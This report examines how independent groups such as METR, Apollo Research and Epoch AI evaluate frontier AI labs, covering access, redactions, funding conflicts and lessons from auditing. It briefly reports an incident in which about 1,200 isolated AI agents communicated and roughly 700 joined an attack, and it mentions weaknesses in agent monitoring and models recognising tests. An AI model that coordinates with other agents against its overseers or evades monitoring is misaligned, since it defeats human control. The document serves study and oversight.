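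The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They say they marked every important removal in the text, including some context about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

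The public probably learned more from the inquiry than it would have from OpenAI's account alone. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outsiders' assessment also informed the company's own analysis. A full explanation would need much more access. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents, and suggests retraining without parts of the data to see what changes.

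### The redacted assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR more time, and METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined effort equaled that of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year's work for one person. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing, staffing, test scores and AI use. As usual, METR accepted free tokens but no payment.

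METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, and said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence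 it could and could not discuss.

This was more open than the rule for the Frontier Risk Report, which allowed smaller omissions to go unmarked. But a list of what is missing doesn't let other experts weigh the evidence itself. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would have been especially useful.

Anthropic's reason is believable, because details of how a lab trains its models faster would help its rivals. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it ordinary business reasons to control what investors read. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. Still, Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that was awkward for the company, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had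 just called for slower progress.

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as significant but smaller than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic suspected was too high, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Someone with only the public report could not have known how close Anthropic was to its own cutoff.

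In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but did not. It had less formal power over the November assessment but removed far more from it, probably because METR had seen far more. Deeper access can improve an evaluator's judgment while leaving the public with less of the evidence behind it.

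### Should evaluators work inside the labs?

METR's work at Anthropic was an embedded assessment, in which outsiders get access similar to employees', usually in the company's offices. In the first, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In September Amodei promised to make such access permanent, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge.

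Companies used to give outside evaluators a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while the company is still using it internally. The paper also argues that such testing reveals little about the company's own controls, on which many of the risks depend, and doesn't solve the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested. Apollo notes that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

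Apollo Research thinks that specialists who work with several labs can build up expertise that no single lab would pay to develop. It also says an outsider can examine sensitive material and publish only the conclusion, which makes a company's claims more credible without revealing its secrets. Apollo hopes to do this work, so it has an interest in companies accepting the argument. But its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore them.

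OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the terms. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions.

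Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but it may also keep an employee's warning from reaching the public if no document supports it.

METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one large training run and with the access they have agreed on. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compared this arrangement to contract work. He welcomed all four agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

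Some critics object to the secrecy. Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on "opaque judgment". She pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can report a conclusion without publishing every receipt because other auditors know the method. AI evaluators are still inventing their methods, so readers are much less able to judge a conclusion published without the evidence behind it.

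Evaluators can also benefit from secrecy, because a company that learns the questions in a private test can train its next model to pass. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a good arrangement has to protect both sides' secrets. That is harder when the evaluator works on the company's own computers.

Companies worry about security as well. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier that year. In March attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

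These incidents are a reason to be cautious about sending secrets to a small nonprofit, but they also support having its staff work in the company's office. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company can protect information better if evaluators use its machines and leave the data there. Evaluators will still remember what they learn, and may overhear things outside their assignment. The paper suggests limiting their access to what the task requires and making them wait before joining a competitor, as some American bank examiners must before working for a bank they supervised.

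Working in the same office for months also makes it harder to be critical. SE Gyges, who writes an AI newsletter, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) that it is not. He quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff. He argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. He also thought METR had too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

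METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report suggests that these ties don't stop it from publishing unwelcome conclusions, though they could still affect how thoroughly it investigates or which doubts it raises. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on whether free tokens, and access to internal models that it can't get elsewhere, count as dependence.

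Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators remain in place continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board, or to a government if the board fails to act. Companies could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. These rules would reduce secrecy and make evaluators harder to ignore, but a company that had agreed to them voluntarily could still decline to renew the agreement.

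### Looking in without permission

Outside groups can study a lab without its consent by using public information. Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing, models and effects on users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed many of the questions, so the drop may not be entirely due to companies disclosing less. The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could score well by describing a dangerous model in detail.

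The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes a scorecard on AI companies' safety. A panel of outside experts grades the companies using public documents and their answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. Such grades give companies a reason to publish their policies. But the panel can't tell whether staff follow those policies, and a company may get a low grade because it hasn't disclosed the work it has done.

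Outsiders can also check a company's specific claims. When Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, some people suspected that the restriction was a publicity move. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI examined the public evidence. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Epoch didn't need Anthropic's approval to reach this conclusion, but it could use only the results that Anthropic and others had chosen to release.

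Leaked documents can reveal what a company would not volunteer. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which had allowed romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. Testing the chatbots would not have shown that staff had written down and approved the behavior. But leaks depend on someone taking a large personal risk, and they usually show a few documents out of context.

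Testing a public product can be risky too. The terms of service often forbid harmful requests, attempts to get around safeguards, or automated collection of answers, all of which a safety researcher may need. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues warned that researchers avoid some studies for fear of losing their accounts or facing legal action. Midjourney, for example, suspended the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce frames from well-known films. Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. Special access programs protect only the researchers a company approves, and the company may exclude those it least wants testing its products.

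In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its shift away from its nonprofit origins, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and The Midas Project, a small watchdog group. OpenAI requested information about their funding and any links to Musk, along with much else. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand that included private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode had supported.

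Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind it and who was paying. Subpoenas are normal in American lawsuits, and a defendant can reasonably ask whether its opponent is secretly funding other critics. This reasoning explains the questions about Musk better than the demand for messages about a state bill. Encode and The Midas Project both denied receiving money from Musk. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

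A group that uses only public information has no lab access to lose, but it may still need a lawyer. METR or Apollo could probably pay for one, while a watchdog with one or two employees might have to stop other work to answer a broad subpoena, even if it had done nothing wrong.

### What must companies show?

Most of the deep access described here is voluntary. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must describe their use of outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire any. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and lets companies redact trade secrets and security information from what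 they publish.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's requirements, according to the text quoted by Charnock and colleagues. This check could reveal that a company hasn't followed its published plan, but it isn't an independent judgment of whether the plan is good or the model is safe.

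The European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content used to train their general-purpose models, and to give regulators technical documents on request. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply, and commits those that sign it to outside evaluations of their riskiest models. Companies are exempt in some cases, such as when a new model is no riskier than one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025.

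The code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it precisely. It refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On that reading, a company could sometimes satisfy the code by letting an evaluator send prompts to a model and giving the evaluator very little other information.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand access to a model, including its source code, and to appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission could choose a nonprofit for that work, and the company could not simply end the arrangement. But none of these laws lets a nonprofit demand access for itself.

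## Should evaluators take money from the companies they evaluate?

A lab that decides who may examine its models can also offer to pay for the work. The money would let an evaluator hire more people and test each model for longer, and donors would no longer have to pay for evaluations of very rich companies. But an evaluator that depends on these fees can lose its next contract by writing a harsh report. METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI have each adopted a different policy.

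| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from AI companies | None | Fees at market rates | Fees for some projects |
| Other income | Donations and a small EU contract | Investors and some grants | Grants, mostly from Coefficient |
| Main safeguard | Refuses gifts from frontier lab employees or at their direction | Refuses fees tied to results, and other grants or investments from clients | Keeps editorial control and lists its donors and clients |

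### Free tokens, market rates and a client list

METR now refuses all donations from individual lab employees. In an older fundraising message, it was open to such donations as long as it excluded senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. On its 2024 revenue of $13.6m, that limit would have allowed almost $6.8m from employees of the companies it tests.

METR accepts a lot of in-kind support in the form of free access to the companies' models. Several labs have let it use their models for general research even when it was not evaluating anything for them. METR's account of its funding gives no value for this access, whereas MATS, a training program, reports in *Financial Transparency* that the ChatGPT and Codex access OpenAI gave it in March 2026 was worth $120,000. METR did disclose the credits it used in the Hugging Face investigation, which were worth only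 about 0.6% of the funding commitments it reported in August. So it could probably afford to buy the tokens for its general research.

If evaluators bought services from AI companies instead of accepting them free, the companies would have one less favor they could threaten to withdraw. But safety donors would then be paying AI companies for something that costs the companies less than the list price.

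*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's sensible test for conflicts of interest among its staff. METR writes down the full details and asks whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Most readers would probably accept free tokens for the evaluation itself, much as they accept that car magazines borrow cars from manufacturers. Unlimited free use for unrelated work is harder to defend, and readers can't judge it without knowing how much it is worth.

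Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluation should grow into a field like larger, established industries and that, until something better exists, whoever asks for the work should generally pay a fair market price. Apollo turns down work if the pay depends on the outcome or if the work would misrepresent its research. It takes no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

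These rules prevent the most blatant deals, but a client can still reward a favorable report by hiring Apollo again, without any contract mentioning it. A researcher who owns shares in a lab can step aside from an evaluation, but recusal can't remove Apollo's own interest in the lab's next contract.

The ban on investments is stricter than it may look, because other evaluators accept them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, has a standard called AEF-1 that bars the company being evaluated from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose a competitor's stake but does not expressly forbid a competitor's control. He adds that public information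 doesn't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations, which write guidelines for doctors, count a tie to the maker of a competing drug as a conflict of interest. A panelist with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of future access, which affects METR as much as any paid group.

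Epoch AI combines grants with commercial work. Its *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, which total about $50m since 2022, with about 96% from Coefficient. Epoch has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as for investment firms, governments and METR. It prefers projects whose results it can publish, asks for full editorial independence, and tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidize its clients.

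Epoch names its clients but doesn't list what they paid. Readers can therefore see that Epoch depends heavily on Coefficient, but not whether OpenAI paid it $50,000 or $5m. Epoch also invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, so it stands to gain if the industry it measures does well.

### What happened with FrontierMath

Epoch became more open about its clients after a dispute over FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics. It published the test in November 2024, with hundreds of new problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. At about the same time, Epoch updated its paper on the test to thank OpenAI for its support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

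OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which it owned, and had access to them and most of their solutions. Epoch planned to hold back the solutions to 50 problems to check OpenAI's results, but it was still finishing that set in January 2025, a month after the o3 announcement. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the material, but only verbally.

Many of the mathematicians didn't know about OpenAI's role. In January a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not been told about it. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, then reported that six mathematicians who had contributed a lot did not know that OpenAI would have access its rivals lacked, and that most were unsure they would have taken part if they had known. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had told some contributors that a lab was paying, but had not done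 so consistently and had not named the lab. Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

OpenAI could have benefited from its access, which its rivals lacked, without breaking its promise. A company that can read a test can see which kinds of problem its model fails, then look for similar training material elsewhere. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI's own test had used more computing power, a different set of problems and an earlier version of the model, so Epoch's result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But for the previous four months, the only published score had come from OpenAI, which owned most of the questions.

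Later results give some reassurance that OpenAI's access to problems did not raise its score. In Tier 4, a harder set, OpenAI could see 28 of the private problems and Epoch kept 20 to itself. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). A model that had learned from leaked answers should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. However, the numbers are small, and the two groups may differ in difficulty.

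After the dispute, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they begin, and to disclose both publicly. It continued to work for OpenAI, which hired it in 2026 to audit FrontierMath's data and to work on a verifier for a new collection of open problems. It has also found other backers. Schmidt Sciences paid for the collection's pilot, and Coefficient gave $70,000 to improve the original benchmark.

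OpenAI paid for a test that became widely used, and Epoch might not have found another sponsor willing to buy 300 research-level problems. Epoch's reputation suffered mostly because the funding was secret. Disclosure can fix that, but it doesn't give other labs the same access to the questions, so Epoch still has to hide some of them from OpenAI.

### Apollo becomes a company

Apollo Research left its fiscal sponsor in January 2026 to become a public benefit corporation. It said demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also expects AI safety to become a large market and wants to help shape it.

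The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's first round of investment. Other investors included Macroscopic Ventures, Juniper Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. None of the investors Apollo named is a frontier lab. Most of the new money is for a product team, separate from the researchers, that builds tools to monitor and control AI coding agents. Charitable donors still pay for Apollo's governance work and part of its research.

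Apollo itself hired the firm that valued the intellectual property it bought from the nonprofit, although the sponsor, as legal owner, would normally have had to accept the valuation. Apollo intends the nonprofit's remaining money to go to related work, such as helping the field of evaluation grow.

To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors". They must be independent of the company and its funders, and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024 and publicly criticized its approach to safety. The board had only three seats in January.

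On a three-person board, the mission director can cast the deciding vote if the other two disagree, but loses if they agree. Adding a fourth and then a fifth seat reduces the mission director's share of the votes from 33% to 25% and then 20%. The share returns to a third only when the board reaches six and the second mission director joins, and even then the other four can outvote them.

Apollo's announcement mentions no veto over decisions such as selling the company or dropping an evaluation. Under the usual rules for Delaware companies, a board can act without a meeting only if every director agrees in writing, so one mission director could force a discussion but not prevent a decision. Directors also have a right to see the company's records, so Kokotajlo could find out about a softened report, argue against it and resign publicly. The threat of resignation would be serious because Apollo's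 business depends on its credibility, but he could use it only once. A written list of decisions that need a mission director's consent would give more dependable protection.

The product business complicates the conflict of interest. Apollo is first seeking customers at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, and some of those developers are the labs it evaluates. If a lab bought Apollo's monitoring software for $5m a year and its evaluations for $1m, a harsh report could put $6m at risk. Apollo's published rule forbids separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates, but it doesn't cover software sales.

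Selling these tools could also bias Apollo in the opposite direction, because a finding that AI agents deceive their users helps sell software that detects deception. And if Apollo evaluated a lab's safeguards while the lab was using Apollo's monitor, it would be evaluating its own product. Keeping the product team separate helps with the daily temptations, but both teams have the same chief executive and shareholders. Apollo could avoid much of this conflict of interest by refusing to sell tools to any lab whose models it evaluates, but it would then lose some of the most valuable customers.

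### Auditors and rating agencies

American public companies have had to hire outside auditors since the 1930s, and they pay the auditors themselves. Arthur Andersen earned $25m for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27m for consulting and other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding enormous debts, and Andersen soon collapsed too.

The $52m Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Andersen would have passed a simple test of financial dependence. But Enron was one of the most important clients of the Houston office that handled its audit. AI evaluators are in a weaker position than Andersen because they have few possible clients. A firm that earned equal fees from five frontier labs would lose a fifth of that income if one left.

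After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from managers to independent members of the client's board and created a public body to inspect auditors' work. Companies still pay for their own audits. A similar consulting ban in AI would probably stop Apollo from selling monitoring software to a lab it evaluated.

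Payment from a company doesn't always corrupt an audit. In 2002 Mark DeFond and colleagues found no link between an auditor's consulting fees and its willingness to warn that a client might go out of business. They suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the fees. AI evaluators also have reputations to protect, but investors can't easily sue them over a bad assessment, and no official body inspects their files. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR called its early work on GPT-4 and Claude "informal pilots" that nobody should consider audits.

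Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, are a less comforting example. Investors once paid for these ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issue the bonds. An issuer could then ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. During the housing boom of the 2000s, agencies gave their top grade, triple-A, to thousands of securities built from risky mortgages. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

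The housing crash alone can't show that payment was to blame, since many people with no such conflict also misjudged the market. Better evidence comes from the period when Moody's charged bond issuers and Standard & Poor's didn't. Moody's began in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until it began charging issuers too, when its ratings rose to match. The increase came in bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where an agency had the most to gain from being generous.

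That is close to an ideal test for capture. A similar test in AI would need a paid evaluator and an unpaid one to test the same models for several years, preferably with one of them changing its policy on payment partway through. Apollo and METR have sometimes examined the same companies, but they look for different things and have had different access.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the regulator for two years, randomly assigning 233 of 473 factories to new rules and leaving the rest under the existing ones.

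The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

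Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors made up passing results, since careless measurement would have produced errors in both directions.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both the old and new rules reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. Gujarat later adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

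A hypothetical example shows why the package worked. Suppose an evaluator would earn $400,000 a year in profit from a lab for five more years if it kept the work, and an honest but harsh report would cut its chance of keeping the work from 90% to 50%. Honesty would then cost it 40% of $2m, or $800,000, in expected profit. If a falsely favorable report had a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost $5m in other business, the expected cost of lying would be only $250,000, so a selfish evaluator would lie. It would tell the truth if the chance of exposure rose above 16%, which repeat measurements can achieve, or if the lab had no say in who got the next job, because honesty would then cost it nothing.

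Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so their results can't show whether random assignment alone would have been enough. This matters for AI because repeat checks are the hardest part to reproduce. A second inspector can measure the particles in a factory's smoke and compare them with a legal limit. Without settled methods for judging AI risks, two honest evaluators could reach different answers, and a bonus for agreeing might lead them to copy each other.

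A second evaluator could still repeat a sample of simpler tests, such as whether a model can break into a particular computer network, but it would need the same access as the first. Outsiders could not have checked METR's November assessment of Anthropic in this way because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

Random assignment is easier to arrange, even with few evaluators. If only three groups were competent to examine a lab's control of its agents, choosing one at random would still stop the lab from picking the most lenient. But the lab would have to let people it didn't choose into its offices, and no company has offered to do that.

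### Who should choose the evaluator?

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Whom the evaluator must please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | The company | The company | The company |
| Voluntary industry pool | Several companies, sometimes with donors | The pool's managers | Companies that can stop contributing |
| Compulsory levy | Every large developer | A regulator | The regulator |
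| Government contract | Taxpayers | The agency | The agency |
| Donations | Philanthropists | The evaluator offers and the company agrees | Donors, and the company for access |
| Licensed evaluators | Usually the company | The company, from an approved list | The company and the licensing body |

Anthropic's partnership with the consulting company Accenture is the largest arrangement so far in which an AI company pays its evaluator directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1bn over five years to build up this kind of work. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic thinks pooled or government money would be better, but will pay directly because neither system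 exists yet.

Even $200m a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70bn, so it doesn't need Anthropic's fees to survive. But Enron's share of Andersen's revenue was small too, and the people at Faculty whose jobs depend on the contract have more to lose than Accenture as a whole. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and would find it awkward to warn the public about that product.

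Anthropic also chose its other evaluators. It is working with METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and was in early talks with Hugging Face in October. Having several evaluators makes it harder for any one of them to hide a serious problem, but Anthropic could still leave out a group it expected to be difficult.

When companies pool their funding, a company can't reward an evaluator directly, but much depends on who runs the pool. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with help from several philanthropists, promising more than $10m for independent research, including better ways to test models. The nonprofit Meridian Institute managed the fund at first. After the institute closed in 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, took over running it.

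The fund appears to be winding down. A single round used more than $5m of the roughly $10m originally promised, and the fund isn't in Manifund's November 2026 table of safety funders. The labs could easily have replaced the money. If Anthropic spends its $1bn evenly over five years, it will spend $10m in less than three weeks. A voluntary pool can disappear because its contributors lose interest, without anyone deciding to punish an evaluator.

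A compulsory levy on AI developers would be more secure. Fees from American nuclear power plants cover most of their regulator's costs, and the regulator decides which inspectors to send. An AI levy could work the same way, or it could pay nonprofits and companies chosen by the regulator. Developers could no longer drop a critical evaluator, but they would have more reason to lobby the regulator, and a hostile or careless government could choose poor evaluators for every developer at once.

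Government contracts already exist on a small scale. METR advises the European AI Office on how to judge whether people could lose control of an AI system, and Epoch has also worked for the office. A company can't end such a contract. But advising the office doesn't give METR an official order to inspect a particular lab, and the agency chooses the questions. An agency can also learn enough from such contracts to tell a good evaluation from a poor one, which it would need to do before running a levy or a licensing system.

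Donor funding gives evaluators the most freedom to choose what they study. It also gives profitable companies a free service, and the evaluator still needs their permission to see private information. Some of the largest donors own shares in AI companies, so refusing payment from the labs doesn't remove every financial tie to the industry.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators, including the donor-funded groups, too close to the top companies. One possible alternative is a contractor such as Booz Allen, which tests AI systems for its clients. Eric Syphard, its head of AI, complained that many evaluations focus on performance and neglect matters such as how often a model creates security flaws in software. Booz Allen may well be good at finding such flaws, but if a lab hired it directly,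 it would have the same reason as any other paid evaluator to keep the client happy.

Licensing evaluators would set a minimum standard. SB 813, a 2025 California bill that did not pass that year, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, who would gain some protection from lawsuits in return. Developers would then have a strong reason to look for the most lenient approved body, as bond issuers did with rating agencies. Evaluators would also compete for customers by being lenient, unless the state checked their work or assigned them to developers. Illinois's new audit requirement has a similar weakness because developers hire their own auditors.

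Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Rivals have the skills to do this and a motive to look hard for faults, but they would also have reasons to exaggerate those faults and copy what they saw. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5m to $20m for starting independently supervised inspections between frontier labs. The supervisor would have to stop inspectors from taking secrets back to their own labs and judge whether their complaints were fair, so the labs would still need to agree on a supervisor whom neither of them paid.

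## Can groups funded by AI wealth stay independent?

METR refuses money from AI companies and their staff. But many of the donors who support other safety groups have invested in those companies, and thousands of Anthropic employees may soon become donors too because of the company's stock market listing in November 2026. A group that depends on these donors could lose money because it criticized Anthropic or because AI shares fell. Some groups with such donors still criticize the company in public, so it is easier to show that this funding puts their budgets at risk than that it makes them less honest.

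### Who owns the shares

Several of Anthropic's first large investors were already worried about AI. The company announced in May 2021 that Jaan Tallinn had led its $124m funding round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and a Swiss foundation now called Macroscopic. All four now fund AI safety, Tallinn mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Moskovitz through Coefficient Giving and Schmidt through Schmidt Sciences.

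An old announcement of who bought shares doesn't show who still owns them. The size of Tallinn's current stake is unclear. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson's statement to The New York Times, repeated in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

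The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a much larger holding. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, it put the foundation's stake at about 26% of the company, then worth around $130bn. OpenAI has raised more money since, so both figures have probably changed. The foundation also appoints the company's directors, and at the time of the reorganization nearly all of the foundation's directors sat on the company's board. So an evaluator that applied to the foundation for a grant would be asking the people in charge of OpenAI to fund criticism of the company.

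The share of AI safety funding that comes from AI wealth depends on how AI wealth is defined. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for about 13% of the AI safety funding that Manifund expects in 2026. Adding Coefficient, SFF, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences raises the share to 77%. That higher figure overstates the share from AI wealth, because Moskovitz, Tallinn and Schmidt, who fund three of these groups, were rich before they invested in Anthropic. But Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and Schmidt at Google, and both companies now build AI models, so their older money also has some connection to the industry.

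### Anthropic's listing and the pledges

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 and began trading on 19 November. The shares closed near $97 that day and fell to about $85 the next. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* that each of the seven founders still holds between 237 million and 241 million shares, worth roughly $20bn.

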